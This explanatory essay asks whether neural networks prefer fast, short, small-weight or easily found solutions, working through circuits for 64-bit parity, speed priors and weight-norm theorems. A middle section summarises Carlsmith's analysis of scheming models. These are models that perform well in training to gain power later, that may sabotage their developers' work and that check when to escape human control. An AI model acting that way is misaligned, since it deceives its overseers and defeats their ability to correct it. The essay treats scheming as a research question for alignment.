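# Speed, simplicity, weight norm or ease of discovery: what explains the inductive bias of neural networks?

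## What are the four explanations, and why does it matter which is right?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It is made of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear rule to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. One common rule, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Running an input through all the layers once is called a forward pass. Designers usually fix the number of layers before training, so easy and hard inputs go through the same number.

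The layer count limits the network's serial depth, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes the computation of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, wider but never deeper, because within one pass information moves up only one layer per step. The model gains depth only by producing a token (a word or piece of a word) and reading it back in, which starts another pass. They trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, to multiply out sequences of 8 to 128 elements of a finite group. Models that wrote down the running product solved every length. Those that had to answer in a single pass did well only on sequences short enough for one pass to track, and extra layers increased the length at which their performance collapsed.

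Training sets the parameters. It starts from random values and compares the network's outputs on some examples with the right answers. A loss function turns the errors into one number, and the gradient g of that number gives, for every parameter, the direction in which the loss rises. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way:

θ ← θ − γg

Here θ denotes the parameters, and γ is the learning rate, or step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates g from a small random batch of examples at each update. Many training recipes add weight decay, which also shrinks the parameters slightly at each update: θ ← (1 − γλ)θ − γg, where λ is a small constant.

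Training data rarely determine a single solution. There are 2^64 possible strings of 64 bits, about 18 billion billion, and a training set of a million strings leaves the right output for all the others undetermined. Functions that agree on the training set can disagree on almost all other inputs. A network can also implement the same function in many ways. Some differ trivially, such as when two units in a layer are swapped, and some use different algorithms. Inductive bias is whatever leads training to one solution over others that fit the training data equally well.

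Trained networks often settle on solutions that look shallow or need little computation, and there are four candidate explanations. The first is a speed bias, which would be a preference, among solutions that fit equally well, for those that need less computation per input, specifically because they need less. Its formal relative, the speed prior, is a probability distribution over programs that gives less weight to slower ones. The second is that training may prefer solutions with a short description length, the number of bits it takes to write a solution down in a chosen language. The theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes the function f, whatever its running time. The third is weight norm, the overall size of the parameters, usually measured as the sum of their squares (L2) or of their absolute values (L1). Weight decay directly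 reduces it, and solutions with small weights may happen to need little computation. The fourth is ease of discovery, which is how readily gradient descent reaches a solution from a usual starting point, regardless of how good, short or fast that solution is.

### The parity of 64 bits

The four explanations are easier to tell apart using one example function, parity. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Here are three ways to compute it for 64 bits.

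To compute the parity of 64 bits, a loop starts with 0, reads the bits in order and flips its value whenever it meets a 1. This takes 64 steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. A tree instead pairs up the bits and computes the parity of each pair with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. It then pairs up the 32 results and repeats the process until one bit remains. A balanced tree over n bits uses n − 1 XOR gates and has depth log2 n (Xu, 2021, *Separating Circuits*), so 64 bits need 63 gates in six levels. No circuit of two-input gates can compute parity in fewer than six levels, because any function that depends on all n of its inputs needs depth at least log2 n (*Circuit Depth Reductions*, 2018).

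The remaining option is a two-level formula known as a DNF, which is a list of patterns joined by OR. Each pattern is an AND of conditions on single bits. If a pattern left out one of the 64 bits, flipping that bit would change the parity but the pattern would still match, so the formula would give a wrong answer. Every pattern must therefore include all 64 bits and can match only one string. Half of all strings have odd parity, so, as Xu shows, the formula needs 2^63 patterns, about nine billion billion.

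| | Serial depth | Total work | Length when written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 64 steps | 64 flips or non-flips | one short rule |
| Tree | 6 levels | 63 XOR gates | one short rule and a pairing scheme |
| Two-level formula | 2 levels | 2^63 patterns of 64 conditions | 2^63 patterns |

By serial depth, the formula is fastest and the loop is slowest. By total work, which is the total number of operations, whether sequential or parallel, the tree and the loop are nearly equal and the formula is far from either. Serial depth and total work both measure speed, but serial depth matters to someone who is waiting for an answer and has unlimited parallel hardware, while total work matters to someone who pays for the electricity. The claim that training prefers "fast" solutions is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the measure.

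Adding a little depth can greatly reduce a circuit's size. If AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs, Xu's general three-level construction needs at most 64 × 2^8 = 16,384 gates, so a circuit with one extra level is a small fraction of the formula's size. But no fixed depth keeps parity circuits small as the strings get longer. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that constant-depth AND/OR circuits cannot compute parity at a size that grows only polynomially with input length.

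Depth also depends on what counts as one step. Built from two-input AND and OR gates, the tree has 12 levels instead of six, and the loop about 126 instead of 64. The two-level formula loses its lead: an AND of 64 conditions takes six levels of two-input gates and an OR of 2^63 patterns takes another 63. That makes 69 levels, still fewer than the loop needs but far more than the tree. A neural network errs in the opposite direction, since one of its units can add up all 64 bits at once. He and colleagues make the same point about transformers, whose circuit equivalent includes majority gates that count within a single layer. With s as the number of ones, the expression

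ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − … − 2·ReLU(s − 63)

zigzags between 0 and 1 and gives the parity exactly. That is one hidden layer of 64 units, with 64 incoming weights each, and so about four thousand multiplications. Shallow solutions of this function do not have to be enormous, provided that the network can count.

If simplicity means short description length, it favours the loop over the tree and the tree over the formula. The formula is likely to be much longer than the tree in any language if its patterns have to be written out, though a short program could print it. Whether the loop is shorter than the tree depends more on the language. In a language that has repetition, the loop is one line. In a language that only lists gates and their connections, the tree and an unrolled loop each take roughly 900 bits (63 gates, each with two inputs chosen from 127 wires, at seven bits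 per input). K(f) is the same for all three because it depends only on the function, and they compute the same function. A preference for functions with low K(f) could therefore explain why a network learns parity instead of some irregular rule that fits the same examples, but not why it computes parity with a tree.

The weight norm follows the list-of-gates pattern. Two ReLU units can act as an XOR gate, and in a simple construction the squares of that gate's weights and offsets add up to 10. The total is 630 for a tree in which every gate has its own weights, and at least as much for an unrolled loop. A looped network applies the same block of parameters repeatedly, so it needs only one copy of the gate's weights and its total is about 10. The single-layer counting network is the shallowest of the practical solutions, but its incoming weights alone contribute 4,096 before any rescaling.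 A bias toward small weights would therefore favor a different solution here than a bias toward low serial depth.

Ease of discovery follows none of these rankings, because it depends on the initial weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proved this dependence for parity on two-layer ReLU networks in *Learning High-Degree Parities*. Gradient descent learns the parity of all d bits in a number of steps polynomial in d if each weight starts as a random choice between +1 and −1. With Gaussian (bell-curve) starting weights and everything else the same, the network is still no better than chance after polynomially many steps.

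If the bits are written as +1 and −1, a hidden unit whose weights are also +1 or −1 computes a sum that depends only on the number of places where its weights and the input disagree. Whether that number is odd or even depends only on the parity of the input and the parity of the unit's weights. Every hidden unit therefore carries a faint signal about the right answer before training, and with enough units, a single full gradient step on the output weights can combine these signals and classify every input correctly. With Gaussian weights, the sum no longer gives this count. The average gradient for parity then differs only by an exponentially small amount from the gradient for random labels, so it gives almost no information about parity to train on.

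Abbe and colleagues also ran experiments not covered by the theorem, on four-layer networks with 50-bit inputs. The networks still learned somewhat when small Gaussian noise was added to the ±1 starting weights, though not with longer inputs. They failed to learn when the starting weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2, or when a share of the ±1 weights was set to zero. So the favourable start is rather special. The same solutions exist in the network whichever start is used, with the same depth, length and weights, so a theory based only on the properties of finished solutions can't explain why training succeeds from one start and fails from another.

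Whether the training data include intermediate steps can matter as much as the starting weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work by Hahn and Rofin in which the loss landscape for transformers on parity is very steep, and proves that learning becomes much easier when the model writes out intermediate steps. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows how this happens in a one-layer transformer that learns the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. The proof breaks the problem into a tree of two-bit parities. Gradient descent first solves those at the bottom, and each further update solves the next level up.

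### Why the answer matters for scheming

Much of the interest in this question comes from a worry that advanced AI systems might scheme. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, defines schemers as models that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Carlsmith's subjective probability of scheming was about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its own situation, and is trained with standard methods on varied, long real-world tasks. Because a schemer would also behave well on tests of its motives, part of the case has to rest on theory about which kinds of model training tends to produce. Two of the arguments he examines concern speed and simplicity.

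The speed argument counts against schemers. A model that wants what training rewards can start on the task directly. A schemer, as Carlsmith describes it, has to reason from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training, and it has to keep checking whether it is time to escape human control. It may also sabotage its developers' work in the meantime, which it would then have to hide. The literature calls the burden of this extra reasoning "speed costs". Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. If deciding to play along takes at least ten steps, and the useful work can't start until those steps are done, the schemer gives up about 0.1% of its computation.

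People often argue that simplicity favours schemers, because almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well in training. Training can therefore pick the simplest of these goals, whereas a model that honestly pursues the intended goal must represent that goal, however complex it is. Carlsmith complains that discussions of this argument are vague about what simplicity means, and he distinguishes two notions. "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the code needed to express the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, and is related to K(f). Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose 2022 analysis Carlsmith is answering, relies on this notion. "Parameter simplicity" is the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith prefers this notion because parameters are a resource that SGD actually has to manage, and because it does not depend on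 an arbitrary choice of language. He also suggests that training might favour parameter simplicity because parameters that one task leaves free can improve performance on another.

Carlsmith doubts that the advantage is large. Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters, a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the advantage, because a schemer needs to understand honesty and reward as well as any other model does. It saves parameters only in pointing its motives at one concept rather than another, and a second rough calculation puts that saving at 50 parameters. He adds that if SGD selected hard for the simplest goal, we should expect schemers with goals unrelated to their training, such as maximising hydrogen, which he finds implausible.

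The speed penalty is 0.1% of computation and the simplicity benefit is 0.0001% of parameters, so Carlsmith concludes that the penalty probably outweighs the benefit. He calls the calculation hazy. It may not apply to networks that loop, or to models with a memory that spares them from repeating the decision on every pass. The extra reasoning may also need its own parameters, which would make the model less simple as well as slower. And training may be too imprecise for differences this small to matter compared with factors such as how much room a model has to write out its reasoning or when its developers stop training.

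The parity example suggests another reason for caution about the 0.1% figure. Carlsmith words it as a share of compute, but it is a share of serial depth, and it holds only if the rest of the computation has to wait for the scheming steps. He concedes that a model might do some of this reasoning in parallel with its useful work. The scheming would then add to total work but add little or nothing to serial depth, so a bias against total work would penalize it much more than a bias against serial depth would.

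Carlsmith allows speed to count in either of two ways, and the difference matters for what follows. Extra reasoning may lower a model's reward by using up steps that the task needed, or SGD may favour less computation regardless of reward. Only the second is a speed bias, because an inductive bias favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. The first is ordinary competition for a scarce resource. Developers could increase that competition without knowing anything about inductive bias, for instance by putting models under time pressure or limiting their compute, as Carlsmith suggests. Hubinger is pessimistic about such measures. According to Carlsmith, he thinks larger models supply more computation and so make room for simpler algorithms that run longer, which means training favours simplicity more as models grow.

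How reassuring the shallow solutions in existing networks are therefore depends on their cause. A speed bias would penalize a schemer's extra reasoning even where computation is plentiful. A bias toward short descriptions might favor the simpler goal without penalizing that reasoning. If small weights are the cause, the reasoning is penalized only to the extent that it needs weights the model doesn't already use for planning in general. And if gradient descent just reaches shallow solutions first, the properties of the finished schemer hardly matter, and what matters is whether training comes across scheming on its way to something else.

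Looking at the learned solution alone cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose someone trains an untied network, in which every layer has its own parameters, on 64-bit parity and finds that it has learned the six-level tree. A preference for low serial depth would explain why it learned the tree rather than the loop, and a preference for short descriptions or small weights would explain why it did not learn the two-level formula. Ease of discovery would also explain the tree, since gradient descent can learn parity level by level when it gets intermediate steps to learn from. If the network had only ten or twenty layers, a 64-step loop would not have fit, so the loop's absence would not reflect any preference.

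## Can a network with a fixed forward pass be biased toward speed at all?

A twenty-layer network takes the same time to process a 64-bit string whether it has learned the six-level parity tree, some slower method or nothing at all. The hardware carries out every multiplication in every layer, including multiplications by zero, so it is hard to see what a preference for fast solutions could act on. Speed priors come from a theory about programs with different running times, and it helps to know how that theory penalizes running time before asking whether any of it applies to a network with a fixed forward pass.

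### How the formal priors charge for time

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity, Kt, that counts a program's running time as well as its length. For a string x,

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log2 t(p, x)

over all programs p that print x. Here |p| is the program's length in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. K(x) is roughly the first term alone.

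The logarithm comes from the time spent searching. Suppose someone wants x but doesn't know which program prints it, and so runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program p of up to i bits gets 2^(i − |p|) steps. An extra bit of length halves the number of steps a program gets, because there are twice as many programs of that length to try. A program finishes in phase i if |p| + log2 t(p, x) is at most i, so Kt(x), rounded up, is the number of the phase in which x first appears. Levin's measure therefore reflects how long it takes to find x by trial and error, rather than how long the program takes to run once it has been found. This makes it similar to ease of discovery, although the search is exhaustive and doesn't use gradients.

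A prior turns such costs into probabilities. The Solomonoff prior, the standard formal model of a preference for short programs, gives each program the weight 2^(−|p|), and the probability of a string is the total weight of the programs that print it. It ignores running time, and no algorithm can compute it. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a computable alternative, which he called the speed prior. It gives phase i of the search the weight 2^(−i), and within a phase each program that prints x contributes 2^(−|p|). Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that up to a constant factor this amounts to giving each program the weight

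2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

They compared it with a variant of their own, built directly from Kt, in which the weight is

2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

Schmidhuber's original speed prior penalizes program length twice, because a longer program both finishes in a later phase and gets less weight within that phase. It therefore favors brevity, relative to speed, more strongly than the later variant does.

Both priors have two properties that justify the name. First, the total probability of all strings that no program can print within t steps is at most proportional to 1/t. Second, as a string gets longer, programs that fall behind the fastest one by an ever-growing factor contribute a share of its probability that shrinks to zero. The second property holds only in the limit, so a slow program can outweigh a fast one even on very long strings. For example, if one program prints n symbols in n steps and another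 needs n² steps but is 20 bits shorter, the slow program has more weight until the string is about a million symbols long under the Kt-based prior, and about a trillion under Schmidhuber's.

No training procedure computes either prior. Filan and colleagues proved that a predictor using their variant makes only logarithmically many errors on any fixed sequence that some program can generate in polynomial time, so the prior can't itself be computed in polynomial time. If it could, a polynomial-time program could generate a sequence by always choosing the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability, and the predictor would be wrong every time. The same argument rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for Schmidhuber's prior. At most, training a network approximates a prior of this kind.

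### How much slowness costs

A penalty that grows with the logarithm of running time is very weak. The table shows how many bits shorter a slower program must be to get the same weight as a faster one. The last column instead uses a penalty of one bit per step.

| Slower program against faster one | Kt-based prior | Schmidhuber's prior | One bit per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 steps against 6 | 3.4 bits | 1.7 bits | 58 bits |
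| 64,000 steps against 64 | 10 bits | 5 bits | 63,936 bits |
| 10,010 steps against 10,000 | 0.0014 bits | 0.0007 bits | 10 bits |
| 2^69 steps against 64 | 63 bits | 31.5 bits | about 6 × 10^20 bits |

The top row compares the parity loop with the parity tree. A character of ordinary program text takes eight bits, so the tree loses its advantage under Kt if its program is one character longer than the loop's. It probably is longer, since it has to specify a pairing scheme. A thousandfold slowdown adds little more to Kt than one extra character does. The bottom row is the two-level formula, evaluated one condition at a time by a short program that generates its 2^63 patterns. Its Kt is only 63 bits higher than the loop's, equivalent to about eight characters.

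The 3.4 bits also overstate the tree's advantage. Kt counts the steps of a machine that does one thing at a time, and such a machine would evaluate the tree's 63 gates in sequence. The difference from the loop's 64 steps is then about 0.02 bits. To explain why a network learned the tree, a speed prior would have to penalize serial depth, and neither of these does.

If a penalty is linear in the number of steps, the gap it creates between two programs depends on the difference in their running times. If it is logarithmic, the gap depends only on the ratio. The linear rate of one bit per step is arbitrary. At a hundredth of a bit per step, the loop's handicap against the tree is only 0.58 bits, but the thousandfold slowdown in the second row still adds 639 bits. The third row applies to Carlsmith's argument about speed, where a schemer takes about ten extra steps out of 10,000. Levin's penalty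 for those steps would be about 1/700 of a bit, so saving a single bit in describing the schemer's goal would far outweigh it. Whether a speed bias in training matters therefore depends on the form and rate of the penalty.

### Average time, maximum time and circuits

These priors are about programs that print one string. A network computes a function of many inputs, so its running times on all of them have to be reduced to one number. Hubinger's essay *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) treats "the speed prior" as a family of measures with two branches. One combines program length with Turing-machine running time, taken as either the maximum over all inputs or the average over a distribution of them. The other combines the size and depth of circuits.

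A program's average running time can be far below its maximum. A program that checks whether 64 bits are all zero can stop at the first 1, so on random strings it reads about two bits on average but 64 at worst. For parity the two measures agree, because every bit matters on every input. A penalty on the maximum also ignores extra computation on inputs where the program finishes early, so a schemer could do its extra reasoning on easy inputs without increasing the penalty. A penalty on the average would include that reasoning.

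In a circuit every gate operates on every input, so the average and maximum work per input are equal, and the same is true of a forward pass. Hubinger points out that circuit size, unlike Turing-machine time, gives a proper probability distribution by itself. Adding instructions that never execute turns one program into infinitely many others with the same running time, so prior weights that depend only on time add up to infinity. Only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates, because the number of gates is already a kind of description length. The parity tree's 63 gates, for example, took roughly 900 bits to list. A preference for small circuits is therefore both a speed bias, measured by total work, and a simplicity bias, and evidence about circuit size alone can't separate the two.

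Hubinger argues that a strong speed bias would produce memorization, because the fastest way to fit the training data is often to look the answers up. He also describes a learner that predicts the motion of spheres bouncing in a box. If the spheres mostly collide with their neighbours during training, a speed-biased learner saves time by checking only for collisions between neighbours, and its predictions fail once the spheres start to mix. A learner biased toward short descriptions would learn one rule for any pair of spheres.

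A commenter under the essay points out that the claim about memorization doesn't always hold for circuit depth, because a lookup table's depth grows with the logarithm of its number of entries, and some functions are shallower than that. With two-input gates, a circuit that memorizes the odd-parity strings among a million 64-bit training examples needs six levels to match each string and about 19 more to combine the half-million matches. A tree of XOR gates computes parity correctly for every string in just six levels. If AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs, however, the table needs only two levels and is faster than the tree. A reply in the same thread acknowledges that Hubinger's claim assumes the intended function is deeper than a table lookup, but calls this assumption mild for realistic tasks. Perhaps it is, but parity is an exception, and a network that generalizes on such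 a task gives no evidence against a bias toward low depth.

### Belrose's objection and Hubinger's reply

Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher, thinks Solomonoff induction, speed priors and circuit priors are all irrelevant to neural networks, and that people should study how real networks generalize instead. Deep learning, she argued to Hubinger, searches over the parameters of a single arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, rather than over Turing machines or circuits of varying length. She made this objection in the comments on Belrose and Pope (2024), *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which attacks the argument that training is likely to produce schemers because so many different goals would lead a model to scheme.

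Hubinger replied that it is trivial to restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does so. Elsewhere in the discussion, he wrote that he would be happy to count over the actual parameters of a network, but that nobody understands them well enough. He said he therefore uses the most realistic prior he can reason about, such as a circuit prior or a speed prior. Belrose could not see how the restriction would work and asked for an example.

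Lucius Bushnaq explains in *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* how a preference for short descriptions can arise among programs of the same size. Suppose every program is exactly T bits long and all are equally probable. A rule that takes k bits to write leaves T − k bits free, and every way of filling them gives a program that does the same thing. So 2^(T − k) of the 2^T programs implement the rule, a share of 2^(−k), which is the weight the Solomonoff prior would give it. A rule that is ten bits shorter than another gets about a thousand times the weight, even though all the programs are the same length. So Hubinger is right that a fixed size doesn't rule out a preference for short descriptions. Belrose doesn't deny that networks favour simple functions, but she has said that she doesn't mean the Solomonoff prior when she speaks of simplicity.

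The same restriction creates no preference for speed. Programs of a fixed length can still loop for different lengths of time, but a fixed forward pass also fixes the running time. If the running time t is the same for every candidate, the factor 1/t in a speed prior is a constant and cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to one, leaving only a preference for short descriptions. Belrose is therefore right that a speed prior, taken literally as a penalty on running time, has no effect on a network with a fixed forward pass.

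Bushnaq's later work is consistent with this split. *Proof idea*, a sketch from 2025, outlines how one might prove that Bayesian learning on transformers or recurrent networks is equivalent to Solomonoff-style induction over programs with limited length, memory and running time. The number of forward passes sets the time limit, but programs within that limit get no advantage for being faster. If the limit is 10,000 steps, a program that takes 10 steps is treated the same as one that takes 9,999, and one that takes 10,001 is excluded. For plain feedforward networks, Bushnaq expects the relevant quantity to be closer to circuit complexity, which mixes speed with simplicity, than to program length.

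The equivalence is still far from established. One objection, made in a long comment on the sketch, is that program length enters such theories only through the choice of prior, whose influence stays constant as data accumulate. With continuous weights, the dominant quantity is instead the learning coefficient, which describes how tightly the data pin down the parameters and whose influence grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, has since derived an upper bound on the prediction error of Bayesian learning on networks, including on inputs unlike the training data. However, Bayesian learning weighs all parameter settings at once, whereas gradient descent follows a path from one of them. Bushnaq cites parity as a problem that Bayesian learning can solve and gradient descent can't.

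Belrose's objection also undercuts Hubinger's evidence from "double descent" experiments. In these, researchers train models of increasing size, and the error on new data peaks where a model is just large enough to fit its training set. Hubinger treats size as a proxy for computation and concludes that picking the fastest model that fits would be a bad idea. A commenter replies that the experiments mostly vary the width of the layers, so depth hardly changes, and neither does speed on parallel hardware. More importantly, the experimenter sets the size before training starts, so the comparison can't show whether training is biased toward speed.

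### What could still favour fast solutions

An algorithm may need only six levels even though the network always runs twenty. Training could in principle favour solutions that need few levels, which would be a speed bias. Belrose has questioned whether there is a determinate fact about which algorithm a network implements. If there isn't, the number of levels needed is hard to define in general, though it is clear enough for parity circuits. It is hard to find a mechanism for this bias, because the loss has no term for the number of levels in use.

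A limited number of layers may bias a network toward speed. It would exclude solutions that don't fit, such as the parity loop, and it can also favor some of the solutions that do fit over others. For example, instead of using the tree, a circuit could split the 64 bits into eight blocks, work through each block with a chain of seven XOR gates, and then combine the eight results in three more levels. Both circuits have 63 gates, but the tree has six levels and the other has ten. In a residual network, each layer adds its results to a running state, which can hold a value until a later layer uses it, so a gate can go in any layer after the gates it depends on. If the layers are wide enough, there are about 2^179 ways to lay out the tree in twenty layers and about 2^117 for the ten-level circuit. The tree has more because its gates have to come after fewer others.

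If training picked layouts at random, which gradient descent does not do, it would favour the tree by a factor of about 2^63. Levin's time penalty for ten steps instead of six would be less than one bit. The advantage doesn't depend on a shortage of layers, since it settles at around 2^51 in much deeper networks. So a fixed forward pass could in theory produce a strong preference for low serial depth. It is debatable whether this is a speed bias. By Bushnaq's argument, a solution that more parameter settings implement is simpler, because it takes fewer bits to specify, and here the shallower solution is also the simpler one. The effect also requires each layer to have its own parameters. A looped network uses the same block for every step, so it has no separate layers in which to place the gates.

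The other candidate is competition for capacity. Suppose a twelve-layer network has to compute the parity of 64 bits and then carry out six further steps that depend on the answer. The tree uses six layers, so the whole computation just fits, whereas the ten-level circuit would bring the total to sixteen. Training will then favour the tree, but only because the network gets wrong answers with the ten-level circuit. If the task is parity alone, both circuits fit and this bias disappears. Units within a layer can also be scarce, which penalizes total work instead of depth.

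This kind of competition for capacity can look just like a penalty on running time. But if the network has enough layers and units, a wasteful solution no longer displaces anything useful, whereas a penalty on running time would still count against it. Large language models learn a vast range of tasks with one set of parameters, so their capacity may never be plentiful and the competition could be permanent. Small networks trained on a single task usually have capacity to spare, so we can learn little about this competition by studying them.

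A network can be biased toward shorter running time only if its running time depends on what it has learned. Many networks don't meet this condition, even some whose running time varies. A transformer takes longer on a longer input, and a recurrent network takes one step per symbol, but for a given input the time is the same whatever the weights are. The same is true of a looped network that repeats its block a set number of times. Running time does depend on the weights in looped networks with a halting unit, in networks that can output an answer from an intermediate layer, and in language models that can vary how many tokens they write before answering. An ordinary loss function doesn't reward these networks for stopping early. If designers add a penalty for extra steps, called a ponder cost, a network that stops early is fitting the new loss better. Stopping early would be evidence of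 an inductive bias only if it happened without such a penalty.

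## When do small weights mean a short program, and when do they mean little computation?

An ordinary loss function has no term for running time, but weight decay in effect adds the term (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the squared L2 norm of the weights. If solutions with small weights also tend to need little computation, weight decay could produce fast solutions without any bias toward speed. Whether small weights mean little computation depends largely on whether the network's steps share their weights.

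In an invented example, two solutions fit the training data equally well. One applies the same block of weights 64 times in a row, and the block has a squared norm of 100. The other finishes in one pass and has a squared norm of 1,000. Every non-zero weight is +1 or −1, so the squared norm equals the number of multiplications needed to use the weights once.

| | Loop in a tied network | Loop in an untied network | One-pass solution |
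|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | 100 | 6,400 | 1,000 |
| Multiplications per input | 6,400 | 6,400 | 1,000 |
| Blocks run in sequence | 64 | 64 | 1 |

In a looped (weight-tied) network, all 64 uses share one copy of the block, so weight decay favours the loop. In an untied network, every use needs its own copy, so weight decay favours the one-pass solution. With λ = 0.01, the penalty in the tied network is 0.5 for the loop and 5 for the one-pass solution, while in the untied network it is 32 for the loop and 5 for the one-pass solution. The preference flips even though neither network penalizes time and the loop does 6.4 times as much work as the one-pass solution in both. If the loop ran 64,000 times, its norm in the tied network would still be 100. In the untied network, weight decay favours the loop only if it repeats fewer than ten times, in which case it also does less work than the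 one-pass solution.

### Two layers: the norm as the length of a formula

The link between weights and description length is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) studies networks on n input bits in which every first-layer weight is −1, 0 or +1. Each hidden unit's offset is 1 minus the number of its +1 weights. The unit outputs 1 when every bit with a weight of +1 is 1 and every bit with a weight of −1 is 0, and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit with weights +1, 0 and −1 has an offset of 0 and outputs 1 for three-bit strings that start with 1 and end with 0. The output unit outputs 1 if any hidden unit does or, in a negated version, if none does.

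Such a network is a DNF, the two-level formula from the parity example, with one hidden unit per pattern and one non-zero weight per condition. Each non-zero weight is −1 or +1, so the squared norm of the first layer is the number of conditions in the formula. The smallest squared norm that lets such a network compute a function is therefore the length of that function's shortest DNF.

The parity of k bits needs k × 2^(k−1) conditions, which is 32 for four bits and 448 for seven. No function of seven bits needs more, so by this measure parity is as complex as a function can be, even though a one-line program computes it. A small norm here means a short description only in a language that has no loops and can't even reuse intermediate results.

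Mingard also trained these networks on seven-bit inputs, with between 16 and 96 of the 128 possible strings as training data. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work on weights that can take only three values, so he mainly used a sampler that proposes random changes to the weights and accepts or rejects them according to the loss and the norm. In this set-up, weight decay multiplies a function's probability by roughly e^(−λK), where K is the length of its shortest DNF. At λ = 0.01, this factor is about 0.37 times as large for a function whose formula is 100 conditions longer. On four-bit parity, the sampler with weight decay found the shortest formula, which has eight patterns of four conditions each. Weight decay didn't help on parities of more than four bits, because their formulas are too long.

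The exact match depends on Mingard's offsets, which limit each hidden unit to checking for one pattern. The counting network for 64-bit parity, whose units can have any offset, has incoming weights with a squared norm of 4,096, whereas the DNF network would need 64 × 2^63. Because the depth is also fixed at two, the norm measures both formula length and total work, and the result doesn't show how the norm relates to serial depth.

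### Untied layers: the norm as the size of a circuit

A deeper network can compute an intermediate result once and use it in several places, as a circuit does. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, compared circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with residual networks, in which each layer adds something to a running state α:

α ← α + W·ReLU(V·α)

Every layer has its own matrices W and V, so these networks are untied. The quantity he relates to circuit size is a weighted L1 norm. A simplified version is

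R_lin(θ) = Σ |θ_i| × (average change in the output per unit change in θ_i)

so a large weight counts for little if it hardly affects the output.

One half of the proof prunes a network into a small circuit. Jacot motivates this with a rough calculation, replacing each weight with a random value that averages to the original weight but is usually zero if the weight matters little. Let a_i be the size of weight i times its influence on the output, and let r_i be the rate at which it survives. The expected squared error is then about Σ a_i²/r_i, and at most Σ r_i weights survive on average. The best choice is to make r_i proportional to a_i, and then about (Σ a_i)²/ε² surviving weights are enough to keep the error down to ε. If R_lin is 10 and the acceptable error is 0.1, about 10,000 connections are enough, whether the network started with a million or a billion.

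The rigorous version uses a more complicated measure, R, which also accounts for how large the activations can get and how strongly later layers can amplify an error. Jacot considers real-valued functions that a circuit can approximate to within an error of ε using about ε^(−γ) gates. Estimating an average by random sampling (the Monte Carlo method) takes about ε^(−2) samples, so he calls the case γ > 2 "Harder than Monte Carlo". In this regime, a circuit can approximate a sum of many functions by computing a random selection of them, with many coarse approximations and only a few fine ones. The difficulty of the sum is then at most a constant times the total difficulty of its terms, however many there are. A layer is a sum over its units, so the size of the circuit depends on the layer's weights and not on how many units it has. Jacot estimates that γ is about 18 for language models, well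 above 2, based on how slowly their error falls as they get more data.

The other half builds a network from a circuit. If −1 stands for false and +1 for true, AND is the minimum of two numbers, OR is the maximum and NOT is a change of sign. A few ReLU units can compute each of these. A small change in an intermediate value either reaches a given output at its original size or doesn't reach it at all, so errors don't grow as they pass through the network. The construction also keeps R from growing too large. For functions of real numbers, Jacot adds up circuits that work on finer and finer grids, each correcting the one before, and interpolates between the grid points.

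Take the smallest R of any network that approximates a function to within ε, and let S = R/ε. Let N be the number of gates in the smallest circuit that does the same. Leaving aside constants, small corrections to the exponents, differences in how the two halves measure error and size, and a condition on smoothness, the two halves together amount to

S ≲ N ≲ S²

If S is 1,000, the smallest circuit has between a thousand and a million gates. Minimising R therefore guarantees a circuit no larger than about the square of the optimal size. If we apply this loosely to 64-bit parity, a preference for small R would exclude the two-level formula, which has 2^63 patterns, but might not favour a circuit of 63 gates over one of 3,000.

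Jacot suspects that the squaring affects only functions whose best circuits pass through very irregular intermediate values. Chains of smooth functions do better. If each link has ten inputs and can be differentiated twice, the guaranteed exponent γ is 6.5, while the optimum is 5 and squaring would give 10. The smoothness condition also means that R doesn't measure computation alone. A sharp threshold takes very few gates, but R can't stay small as the network approximates the jump more closely.

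A small R means that some small circuit computes almost the same function as the network. Running the network itself can still take a lot of computation, because the hardware carries out every multiplication. Suppose we split a ReLU unit into 100 copies and make the incoming and outgoing weights of each copy a tenth as large. The function and the sum of squared weights stay the same, but the copies together take 100 times as many multiplications as the original unit. Pruning can remove nearly all of these multiplications.

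### Does a small norm favour low serial depth?

Jacot's theorem is mainly about total work, but there is a hint of a preference for low depth in the half of the proof that builds networks from circuits. If the levels of a circuit contain n1, n2, …, nL gates, the bound on R grows with

(n1^(2/3) + n2^(2/3) + … + nL^(2/3))^(3/2)

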